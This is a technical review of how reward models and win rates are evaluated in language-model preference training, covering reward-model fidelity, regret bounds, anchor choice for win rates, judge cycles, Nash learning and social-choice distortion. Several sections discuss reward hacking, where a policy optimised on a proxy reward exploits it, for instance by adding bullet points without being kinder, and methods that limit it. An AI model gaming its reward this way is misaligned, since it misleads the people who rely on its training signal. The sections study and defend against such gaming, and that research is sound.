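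Shang and colleagues tested harm-aware accuracy on four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They trained each language model three times with each of 13 reward models, using ArmoRM as the ground truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated better than ordinary accuracy with the gain in ground-truth reward, and choosing the reward model that scored highest on it usually gave up less of the possible gain than choosing by ordinary accuracy. But its Spearman correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level, so none of these would be convincing on its own.

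Giving more weight to examples whose responses the policy was likely to produce didn't consistently help. The choice of examples made a clearer difference. Accuracy on the prompts used for training predicted the results much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2.

Harm-aware accuracy requires sampling from the policy, which takes little compute compared with a training run. Suitable labels are harder to get. Developers often lack labelled examples that match their training prompts, and labels that only rank responses don't show whether a preferred response is excellent or mediocre, which determines whether a low score for it is harmful or beneficial.

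### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some reward models are language models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The researchers used each to train Qwen3-8B with PPO under the same settings. The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, coding, instruction following and general conversation, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

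Lai and colleagues suspected that RRM-32B often reached the right verdict for a bad reason. For instance, a reward model might prefer a kind reply to someone upset about a failed presentation only because it has bullet points. A policy trained with this reward model could learn to add bullet points without making its replies kinder.

To check the reasons, they first had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair. For the HelpSteer3 benchmark, it combined comments from human reviewers. The other two benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and PPE, had only labels, so Gemini saw which response had won and explained why. Gemini then compared the reward model's reasons with the reference in three steps:

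1. It picked out the decisive differences in the reference explanation, such as a factual error.
2. It checked whether the reward model's reasons explicitly named them. Vague praise, such as calling one response more detailed, didn't count.
3. It judged the reasons consistent or inconsistent with the reference.

Among correct verdicts, the share with inconsistent reasons was much higher for RRM-32B on all three benchmarks:

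| Benchmark | Accuracy: RRM-32B | Accuracy: Qwen3-14B | Inconsistent reasons: RRM-32B | Inconsistent reasons: Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

Lai and colleagues define a fidelity score as the share of all pairs with both a correct verdict and consistent reasons. On HelpSteer3, it is 30.6% for RRM-32B and 44.5% for Qwen3-14B. Across seven reward models, the fidelity score's Pearson correlation with the trained policy's average test score was between 0.92 and 0.96, depending on the benchmark, compared with between 0.22 and 0.38 for accuracy.

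That contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations for accuracy rise to between 0.65 and 0.81, while those for the fidelity score are between 0.81 and 0.92. The fidelity score's correlations are still higher, but we can't tell by how much from six reward models in one family.

A training experiment gives better evidence that the reasons matter. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B as a reward model in two ways, rewarding either correct verdicts alone or only correct verdicts with consistent reasons. Training on verdicts alone raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but raised the share of inconsistent reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. Training on both raised accuracy to 76.3% and lowered the share of inconsistent reasons to 29.2%. The policy trained with the verdict-only reward model averaged 59.4 on the tests, and the policy trained with the other averaged 61.7,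 compared with 53.9 before training.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion using human-written reasons. They split each person's explanation into separate points and counted how many also appeared in a model's explanation. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the human points. The best of the 19 models matched only about 40%.

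Above all, developers lack trustworthy reference reasons for these checks. Few datasets include detailed human explanations, and a model given the winner may generate a plausible reason that played no part in the raters' choice. Two people can also prefer the same response for different good reasons. Lai and colleagues found high agreement between Gemini's consistency judgements and human ones (an F1 score of 0.90), but they compared only 53 examples.

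The policy learns only from the verdict, so the written reasons help predict training only if they reflect what determines the verdict, and a language model's stated reasons may not. The check also can't be applied to the many reward models that output only a number.

### Low error and high regret

A more general approach is to measure how far a reward model is from the ground-truth reward, in order to predict regret. Regret is the ground-truth reward lost by optimising for the reward model instead. The obvious measure, average error, can be tiny when regret is large.

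A reward model can have a small average error and still lead to a bad policy. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a reward function multiplied by a very small number is close to its own negative, although the two rank all policies in opposite orders. Training can also make a rare, overrated response common. Suppose the reference model gives a response once in 10,000 tries, and the reward model scores it 1 instead of −1 but scores everything else correctly. The mean squared error on the reference model's responses is only 0.0004. Yet if no other response scores as high as 1, a policy that maximises the reward model's score, without a penalty for departing from the reference model, will always give that bad response.

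Before STARC, *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a distance called EPIC. It first removes differences between two reward functions that can't affect the best policy. For a model that gives one answer per prompt, this means subtracting each prompt's average score. EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two sets of scores over a chosen collection of responses, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Two reward functions that order the responses identically can still have a nonzero distance, because the gaps between their scores must also be proportional.

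Gleave and colleagues prove that regret is at most a constant times K times the EPIC distance. K measures how poorly the chosen collection of responses covers what the optimised policies do. If an optimised policy gives a response half the time and the collection contains it once in a million, K is at least 500,000. The constant includes a factor of 16, so the distance would have to be less than about one millionth for the bound to be useful. A developer can't calculate K without first knowing how the optimised policy will behave.

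STARC distances give a stronger guarantee. They standardise the two reward functions more thoroughly, then bound worst-case regret from above and below, relative to the range of rewards that policies can achieve. Skalse and colleagues prove that any other distance with both bounds must agree with theirs up to constant factors. On 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small artificial environments, a STARC distance had a 0.86 correlation with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

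However, the worst case includes every possible response, and the distance is hard to estimate from samples. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 2, between two reward functions whose true distance was zero. The estimates still ranked the tested reward functions correctly.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, ask instead how far a policy can safely move from the reference model. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the ground-truth reward over the reference model's responses, and they define reward hacking as when optimising such a proxy makes the policy worse than the reference model. In all four realistic settings they tested, including RLHF, the correlation broke down during optimisation and the ground-truth reward fell below its starting level.

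They prove that a penalty based on the χ² divergence can prevent this. The χ² divergence is the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² over the reference model's responses. A version of the argument for one prompt shows how it works. Scale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over those responses, and let ρ be their correlation. If the proxy reward rises by g, the ground-truth reward must rise by at least

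ρg − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − g²).

With ρ = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 at a χ² divergence of 1.25 guarantees a real gain of at least 0.5. A proxy gain of 1.5 at a divergence of 8.5 does not guarantee any real gain, because the lower bound on the real gain is −0.3. A large rise in proxy reward can therefore be less trustworthy than a small one. In all four settings, the χ² penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty.

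A high correlation isn't enough without such a limit. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), agents trained on a proxy reward earned less true reward, even though the two rewards remained strongly correlated over the trained agents' own behaviour.

All of these methods need ground-truth rewards for at least some responses, which preference datasets rarely provide. Researchers can substitute a stronger reward model, as Razin and Shang did with ArmoRM, but this measures agreement with that model rather than with people. Gleave and colleagues suggest that when no ground truth exists, developers could compare reward models trained with different methods or data and trust the largest group that agrees. This can expose an outlier, but it can miss a bias the models share, such as favouring long answers.

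## Which opponent should win rate be measured against?

Every win rate needs an anchor, and Zhang and Ranganath's theorem leaves the choice open. That choice can decide which of two models comes out ahead, even when a Bradley–Terry model describes the raters perfectly. Suppose model A always gives a response with a score of 1, while model B gives one with a score of 4 half the time and −1 the other half. Their win rates against three anchors, each of constant quality, are:

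| Anchor's score | Win rate of A | Win rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.37 |

A response with a score of 1 wins 73% of comparisons against the weakest anchor. Raising its score to 4 adds only 25 percentage points to the win rate, while lowering it to −1 subtracts 46. Against the strongest anchor, the same rise adds 61 points and the same drop subtracts 10. Win rate therefore favours models that avoid bad responses when the anchor is weak, and models that are sometimes excellent when it is strong. In this example, the models' ranking switches at an anchor score of about 0.8.

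Changing the anchor can't reverse the order of two models if one model's scores stochastically dominate the other's on every prompt. Neither A nor B dominates, because B scores above 2 more often and A scores above 0 more often. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds win rate ranks models by mean reward, which is 1.5 for B and 1 for A, so the anchor doesn't affect the order. But we can't estimate this win rate directly from single votes.

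### The best policy and the best attainable policy

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best policy is the same for every anchor, because a response with a higher score is more likely to beat any given opponent. Zhang and Ranganath's proof assumes finite scores and a model flexible enough to give the highest-scoring response to every prompt. In the example, the best policy would always give the response that scores 4. Neither A nor B does that, and knowing the best policy doesn't help rank two policies that fall short of it.

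Training also limits which policies a developer can reach, and the best of these can then depend on the anchor. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three responses that score 0, 0.69 and 2.20. Suppose a policy must give the worst response exactly twice as often as the best. A risky policy could give the worst response two thirds of the time and the best one third, while a steady policy could always give the middle response. All other permitted policies are mixtures of these two.

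The risky policy has a higher mean reward than the steady policy (0.73 to 0.69) and a higher win rate against an anchor that always gives the best response (0.23 to 0.18). The steady policy has the higher win rate against an anchor that always gives the worst response (0.67 to 0.63), and it beats the risky policy in a direct comparison with probability 0.505. Although the restriction looks artificial, a strong KL penalty can have a similar effect by keeping the ratio between two responses' probabilities close to its value in the reference model.

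### Models that beat each other in a circle

In these examples, some policy still beats the others directly. With cyclic preferences, no ranking agrees with all of the direct comparisons. Munos and colleagues adapt an old puzzle about dice to show this. Suppose responses have scores from 1 to 9 and raters always prefer the higher score:

- Model X gives responses scoring 2, 4 and 9 equally often.
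- Model Y gives responses scoring 1, 6 and 8 equally often.
- Model Z gives responses scoring 3, 5 and 7 equally often.

Policy X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each in five of nine comparisons. Z therefore ranks first when X is the anchor, X when Y is the anchor, and Y when Z is the anchor. This happens even though the raters are perfectly consistent about single responses. A Bradley–Terry model would produce almost the same win rates if the scores were ten times as large, so it doesn't rule out cycles between policies either.

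It does rule out cycles between single responses, which can arise when people disagree. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses U, V, W from best to worst, a third rank them V, W, U, and a third rank them W, U, V. Two thirds then prefer U to V, two thirds V to W, and two thirds W to U, although every rater has a consistent ranking. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

### How often judges produce cycles

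There are few good measurements of how often human raters' preferences form Condorcet cycles, because finding a cycle takes many votes on all three pairs and most preference datasets have one vote per pair. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that cycles are very likely under one probabilistic model of preferences, but that doesn't establish how common they are in real votes.

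Language-model judges are easier to test because they can compare every pair. Some cycles come from noise alone. A judge that tossed a coin for each of three pairs would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two judges on AlpacaEval, a common set of test instructions, and showed them each pair of responses in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed a cycle on 4% of prompts when the three models differed clearly in strength and on 8% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23%, only slightly below the coin-toss rate.

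*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested four other judges on summaries of news articles by eight systems. Only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cycles, but eight summaries form 56 triples per document, so 33% to 50% of documents still had at least one cycle. The cycles were concentrated in some documents. On one, 17 of Mistral Small's 56 triples (30.4%) were cycles, more than the 14 that coin tosses would produce on average.

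Many of these cycles seem to be errors. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) discards verdicts that change with the order of the responses, and at most 1.7% of the remaining triples are cycles. In *Who can we trust?* (2026), the judges with the lowest estimated reliability tended to produce the most cycles. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) uses cycles to find unreliable judgements and filter them out. It acknowledges that some cycles may be genuine, for instance when one response is more accurate and another more creative. Filtering out those cycles would remove real preferences.

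Cycles between whole models are rarer still. Xu and colleagues found none among 20 models when they averaged both orders, but the choice of anchor still changed the rankings. They ranked the models 20 times, using each model once as the anchor, and only 20% of the models kept the same position throughout.

Xu and colleagues attribute this instability to intransitive judging. In one of their examples, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model with one score per language model predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also beat Claude 68% of the time, but it won 72%. As with models A and B, a perfectly consistent judge could produce this gap if one model's responses vary more in quality than the other's, so a ranking that changes with the anchor is weak evidence of cycles.

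### A single fixed anchor

Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare every model with one anchor model because this requires fewer comparisons. Comparing all pairs of 22 models takes 231 comparisons per prompt, while using one of them as the anchor takes 21. This method assumes that results against the anchor indicate how the other models compare with each other.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested the shortcut on Arena-Hard's 750 prompts. Five language models judged all pairs of 22 models, so the ranking from each possible anchor could be compared with an all-pairs ranking. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a model of middling strength. Its ranking put only 5 of the 231 pairs of models in a different order from the all-pairs ranking, a Kendall correlation of 0.957. The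 worst anchor was o3, the strongest model, with 21 pairs in a different order. Very weak anchors also did badly.

o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave almost no information about how the other models compared with each other. On average, two models received different verdicts against o3 on only 45% of prompts, compared with 61% against o3 Mini. Ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative anchors, so a developer can check for this problem before running a full evaluation.

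An all-pairs ranking averages over a pool of models, so it probably favours anchors of average strength. But o3 was also the worst anchor when the standard was Arena's ratings from human votes, with a correlation of 0.32 compared with 0.58 for the best anchor. A strong anchor makes sense for testing whether a new model can replace the strongest one, but it is a poor way to rank the other models. A middling anchor has to be replaced as models improve, and the new win rates are then not comparable with the old ones.

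The reference model is a natural opponent for measuring how much preference training helped, and it stays the same throughout a project. Once training has worked well, though, win rates against it become uninformative for comparing trained models. When Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, their RLHF model beat the reference model in 99.0% of comparisons, and a model trained with one version of Nash learning beat it in 98.2%. But when the two trained models were compared directly, the Nash model beat the RLHF model 59.8% of the time.

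Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend measuring against a natural baseline where one exists, but not using those results to compare the other models with each other. With two or three models and no natural baseline, they recommend comparing every pair, which requires no more comparisons than measuring each model against an outside anchor.

### Pools and ratings

Averaging over a pool of opponents makes the result depend less on any one of them. In the theorem's terms, a pool is also an anchor, which answers each prompt with a response from a randomly drawn model. The evaluator still has to decide which models to include. If some opponents score 0 and the rest score 3, A has a higher average win rate than B only if the stronger opponents make up less than about 29% of the pool. A company could therefore put A ahead by adding several near-copies of a weak model to the pool, without changing A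 or B.

Leaderboards usually convert results against a pool into ratings. The Elo system from chess adjusts two players' ratings after every game by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was. The final ratings depend on the order of the games, so Arena's developers chose to fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once. Many leaderboards still convert the fitted scores to Elo's scale, on which a lead of 400 points means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

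A fitted rating can compare models that faced different opponents, but only by assuming that one number per model predicts every result. This assumption fails for B, even though a Bradley–Terry model holds for single responses. Fitting B's rating to its results against the anchor scoring 0 gives 0.51, below A's rating of 1, while fitting it to the results against the anchor scoring 3 gives 2.49. A leaderboard that matches strong models mainly with other strong models can therefore rank models differently from one that matches them at random, however many votes they collect.

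If every model plays every other equally often, the ratings add little to the average win rate. Munos and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to comparisons within a pool reproduces each member's average win rate against that pool, so the ratings and the win rates give the same order. Neither reveals cycles. X, Y and Z would get equal ratings, which predict even results, although each model beats one of the others 56% to 44%.

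Xu and colleagues found that a round robin with fitted ratings agreed slightly better with Arena's human ranking than AlpacaEval's single anchor did. After adjusting for response length, the Kendall correlation was 86.3% for the round robin and 82.1% for the single anchor. For 20 models, that means 13 pairs in the wrong order instead of 17. They also propose a tournament with fewer comparisons, which matches each new model with opponents near its estimated strength. The number of opponents needed grows with the logarithm of the leaderboard's size, and the rankings were almost as good.

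### A policy that no opponent beats

Munos and colleagues avoid choosing an opponent in advance. They look for the policy that does best against whichever opponent is hardest for it:

π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the win rate of π against π′. This is a game between two policies whose win rates add up to 1, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by switching to another policy. By symmetry, the solution wins at least half the time on average against every opponent.

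With the three equal groups of raters, the solution gives U, V and W a third of the time each. Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture represents divided opinion better than a reward model does and is more stable. If the groups instead make up 35%, 33% and 32% of raters, a reward model trained equally on all three pairs scores U highest, so RLHF without a penalty always answers U. If 2% of raters then move from the first group to the second, RLHF always answers V. The Nash policy changes only slightly, from 36% U, 30% V and 34% W to 36% U, 34% V and 30% W.

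To train such a policy, Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which estimates the probability that a rater prefers one response to another. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeatedly compares a response from the current policy with one from a blend of the current policy and the reference model, and makes winning responses more likely. They prove that an idealised version converges to the equilibrium of a game with a KL penalty. After T steps, the policy's KL divergence from that equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the strength of the penalty.

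Zhang and Ranganath point out that the players could instead maximise other h-win rates. If h is the logarithm, an even match gives the two players a total payoff of 2 log 0.5 ≈ −1.39, while a 90–10 match gives them −2.41, so one player's gain no longer equals the other's loss. They see no reason why preference learning should require that equality.

Nash learning is more useful as a training goal than as a metric. Nobody can search every possible policy for the hardest opponent, so an evaluator must use the lowest win rate against any opponent in a pool, or train new models to beat the one under test. The goal also adds nothing when a Bradley–Terry model holds and training can reach any policy, because the solution is then to always give the highest-scoring response. It also ignores how strongly each person prefers one response to another.

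### Two opponents in practice

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) show in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* how much a second opponent can change a comparison. They studied Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), a 2024 method that approximates Nash learning with a loss like DPO's. In each of three rounds, the current model writes five responses per prompt. GPT-4o scores these and a response of its own, and the model trains on pairs with clearly different scores.

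They compared every model with both GPT-4o and the older GPT-4-0613 on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The table gives win rates in per cent for models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The adjusted figures come from a regression that tries to remove the effect of response length.

| Model | Adjusted, against GPT-4o | Adjusted, against GPT-4-0613 | Raw, against GPT-4o | Raw, against GPT-4-0613 |
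|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7 | 49.6 | 35.5 | 62.2 |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 37.0 | 66.4 | 37.6 | 54.1 |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 68.5 |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.6 | 64.9 | 44.7 | 71.4 |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3 | 70.2 | 48.3 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 41.4 | 55.2 | 39.9 | 67.6 |

DPO has a lower length-adjusted win rate than the first two rounds of DNO against GPT-4o, but a higher one against GPT-4-0613. Its raw win rate is lower than both rounds' against both opponents, so the ranking depends on the opponent only after the adjustment for length. DPO's responses averaged about 2,200 characters, compared with 3,300 to 3,600 for those two rounds.

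The ranking by raw win rate also reverses with the opponent. DPO scored 2 points higher than the starting model against GPT-4o but 8 points lower against GPT-4-0613. Each win rate has a standard error of up to 1.9 points, so the 2-point gain could easily be chance. The 8-point drop probably isn't, and a developer who tested only against GPT-4o would have missed it.

The third round of DNO leads in all four columns, so it ranks first against either opponent. That is still limited evidence that it is the best model. Tsai and colleagues trained each model only once, and GPT-4o both supplied the training scores and judged every comparison. They didn't test whether the preferences contained cycles, compare the trained models with each other, or evaluate the average of successive policies, which is what the Nash guarantee applies to. A developer choosing between DPO and an early round of DNO would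 learn more from comparing the two directly on the same 805 prompts than from adding a third opponent.

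## Does a higher win rate mean that people are better served?

Win rate measures how often people prefer a model's responses, but not how much they prefer them. Suppose 60% of users value response A at 0.6 and response B at 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. Each user votes according to a Bradley–Terry model with sharpness s = 10, so a user who values A more than B by d votes for A with probability σ(10d).

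| Users | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of voting for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% who slightly prefer A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 88% |
| 40% who strongly prefer B | 0 | 1 | 0.005% |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.64 | 53% |

Model A wins 53% of comparisons, but model B's average utility is almost twice as high. This happens because the logistic curve flattens out as the gap in utility grows. The users who prefer B have a utility gap five times as large as the other users do, but their votes are only 1.3 times as far from an even split. Similarly, a model that is slightly better at most kinds of request and useless at the rest can win a majority of comparisons against one that handles all of them adequately.

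If every user valued A just 0.011 above B, A would also win 53% of comparisons, and A would then be the right choice. Collecting more votes wouldn't show which case holds. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this ambiguity arises unless the chance of a vote rises linearly with the gap in utility.

Noisier votes can make win rate a better guide. With s = 1, B would win 56% of comparisons in the same population. When s times the gap is small, the logistic curve is nearly straight, so the win rate differs from one half by about s/4 times the difference in average utility. A begins to win most comparisons at about s = 8, where a slight preference decides a vote almost as reliably as a strong one.

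### The distortion of a training method

Gölz and colleagues study how much average utility a training method can lose because it sees only votes. Their model has one prompt, and all users share the same s. For a given population, a method's distortion is

(best attainable average utility) / (average utility of the method's policy),

as the number of votes grows without limit. The method's overall distortion is the worst value over all populations. A method that chose A in the example would have a distortion of 0.64/0.36 ≈ 1.8 there.

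If each user votes once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)),

which is close to s/2 when s is large. The proof uses a population in which every comparison is a tie. With s = 10, suppose about 9% of users value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 91% value the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.02. Every pair then splits the vote evenly, so the votes contain no clue to which response is special. Its average utility is 0.091, compared with 0.018 for each of the others, a ratio of 5. With many responses to choose from, a guess will rarely find it.

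The ratio depends on where zero lies, which can't be inferred from votes. If the 91% valued the special response at 0.50 and the others at 0.52, everyone would vote the same way, but the ratio would be only 1.15. A distortion of 5 therefore shows what could happen when most users get little from any response, not that users typically lose four fifths of the available benefit.

Nash learning, which seeks a policy that no permitted opponent beats, achieves the lowest possible distortion. The proof replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

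σ(s(u − v)) − ½ ≤ s(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(s) − ½)/s.

Here 1/4 is the curve's slope at zero and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and s. Let U be the average utility of the Nash policy and U* that of the best policy. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against the best policy, so averaging the inequality over users and responses gives 0 ≤ s(U/4 − ℓU*). Therefore U*/U is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the lower bound.

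This argument applies to any two models. A model that wins at least half of its comparisons against another must provide at least 4ℓ times the other's average utility, or one fifth of it when s = 10. The win rate must be well above one half to guarantee that the winner has the higher average utility. With s = 10, suppose 80% of users prefer A by 0.25 and 20% prefer B by 1. The average utilities are equal, yet A wins 74% of comparisons, which is about the highest win rate a model can have without a higher average utility.

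| s | Chance of choosing a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Lowest possible distortion | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL penalty | Win rate above which the winner must have higher average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 | 50.5% |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.3 | 5.5 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 | 74% |

Gölz and colleagues use s = 4.6 as an illustration and call the resulting distortion of about 2.3 quite reasonable for a worst case. All these figures assume that every user has the same s. If some people vote inconsistently because they are tired rather than indifferent, the model will underestimate how strong their preferences are.

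### RLHF and the Borda count

RLHF's upper bound in the table is the square of the lowest possible distortion. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether RLHF's distortion can get that high, but they show that it is at least about s for large s, which is twice the distortion of Nash learning.

The reason is that RLHF behaves like the Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. In this setting, a response's Borda score is the probability that a random user prefers it to a random response from the comparison data. In other words, it is the response's win rate when the anchor is the source of the data. Suppose the reward model can give every response its own score and has unlimited votes on independently drawn pairs. When its loss is at a minimum, each response y satisfies

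Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The right-hand side increases with r(y), so ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. RLHF without a KL penalty therefore always gives the response with the highest Borda score.

Nash learning without a penalty corresponds to a different voting rule, maximal lotteries, which chooses a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats. If one response beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery always gives that response. The two rules can disagree even when there is no cycle. Suppose 60% of users rank three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst, 40% rank them Y, Z, X, and votes always follow these rankings. X beats each of the others with 60% of the vote, so Nash learning chooses X. Against an anchor that gives each response a third of the time, X has a win rate of 57% and Y has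 63%, so RLHF chooses Y.

Either choice can be better for users. If the 60% value X, Y and Z at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the 40% value them at 0, 1 and 0.5, then Y has an average utility of 0.94 and X only 0.60. If instead nobody values Y above 0.2, with X's values unchanged, X is far better. Nash learning has the lower worst-case distortion, but it is not necessarily better for every population.

RLHF's choice also depends on how often Z appears in the data. If X and Y are equally common, RLHF chooses X when Z makes up less than 20% of the responses and Y when Z makes up more, although no user ranks Z first. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so an answer's share of the data can be an accident of sampling. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others. This requires a measure of how similar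 two responses are. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that most research on voting and alignment treats responses as unrelated items. Exact copies don't affect maximal lotteries, but near-copies still can.

Many developers record only the majority verdict on each pair. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns RLHF into the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority vote. In the example, RLHF would choose X. It would also treat a 53% majority and a unanimous vote alike, discarding even the limited information that vote shares give about how strongly people feel.

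### The effect of a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with s. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population in which the comparison data and the reference model contain very different responses. A version with s = 10 has these utilities:

| Response | Value to 99.98% of users | Value to 0.02% of users | Chance of beating M |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.1 | 0 | 0.022% |
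| K | 0 | 1 | 0.025% |
| M | 1 | 0 | – |

Suppose M appears in the comparisons 100,000 times as often as J or K. Nearly all the evidence about J and K then comes from their rare wins against M, and K gets the higher reward because it wins slightly more often. This would be harmless if RLHF could choose M, which has the highest reward. But if the reference model almost never produces M, the penalty leaves RLHF to choose between J and K, and it chooses K, whose average utility is about one five-hundredth of J's.

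If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit for any fixed s. Nash learning's distortion is still at most about s/2 in all these settings, measured against the best policy that is at least as close to the reference model.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential growth to the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference model. For RLHF with clipped rewards and a representative range of penalties, distortion is roughly proportional to s times the largest log ratio between the probabilities that the data source and the reference model give a response. If the two are the same, this form of RLHF is within a constant factor of the lowest possible distortion. In a lay summary, the researchers describe the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, and a factor of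 100,000 is extreme. A developer can avoid the problem by collecting comparisons between responses from the model that training will start from, although many public datasets contain other models' responses.

### What this means for leaderboards

A leaderboard that fits one Bradley–Terry score per language model also ranks by Borda score, but it ranks models instead of responses. Gölz and colleagues point out that another model on the list could therefore provide about s times the average utility of the top model, though the gap can't exceed the upper bound for RLHF. They warn that the gap could be unlimited on Chatbot Arena, because it showed new and leading models more often.

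That warning seems too strong, because Chatbot Arena weights votes to correct for uneven sampling, which should restore the ordinary bound. But the weighting can't recover how strongly each visitor preferred an answer. A visitor who finds one answer slightly friendlier casts one vote, and so does a visitor whose code works with only one of the two models. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether maximal lotteries or the Copeland rule would give better rankings. They also don't estimate the loss on any real leaderboard, which would require utilities as well as votes.

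### Axioms for combining preferences

Social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions, also evaluates voting rules by conditions called axioms. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of these to reward models:

- Pareto optimality: if every user prefers one response to another, the reward model should score it higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority verdicts on all pairs form a ranking that the reward model is able to represent, it should produce that ranking.

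They study reward models that compute a weighted sum of fixed features, as a network does if training adjusts only its last layer. They prove that fitting such a model with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a wide class of similar losses, can violate both axioms. In a small example of this, responses have two features, which are worth 1 and 5 per unit to 70% of users and −1 and 0.5 to the other 30%. Every user votes on every pair of responses and always chooses the one they value more.

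| Response | Features | Value to 70% of users | Value to 30% of users | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | (2, 1) | 7 | −1.5 | 1.07 |
| F | (1, 1) | 6 | −0.5 | 0.66 |
| G | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.04 | 0.015 | −0.002 |

Every user prefers H to G, but the reward model learns weights of about 0.41 and 0.24, which score G higher. G and H have such similar features that the weights barely affect the loss on this pair, so the other pairs determine the weights. The learned reward also violates the second axiom, because it does not reproduce the majority ranking of E, F, H, G, although weights of 1 and 5 would.

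The error is tiny here, and real reward models usually also learn their features. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have since shown that Pareto optimality also fails for richer kinds of reward model. Ge and colleagues designed a rule based on Copeland's that satisfies both axioms. They also prove that any rule for linear rewards that uses only majority verdicts must sometimes overrule a unanimous preference, so their rule has to use more than those verdicts. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) treats both axioms as minimum requirements for a ranking that represents human feedback.

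The case for Pareto optimality is strong, and directly measured win rates satisfy it if each user's votes follow a fixed ranking. When everyone prefers H to G, anyone who would choose G over a third response would also choose H over it, so H wins at least as often. But a win rate against a fixed anchor can violate majority consistency, as in the example of X and Y. Whether that is a fault depends on the goal. Majority consistency requires ranking X above Y, even if Y's average utility is 0.94 and X's is 0.60. Someone who cares about average utility has reason to reject this axiom, while someone who thinks each person's vote should count equally might accept it.

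There are also possible goals other than maximising average utility. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response is worth 2 to every user, while another is worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but a rule that maximises the product of utilities chooses the first, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

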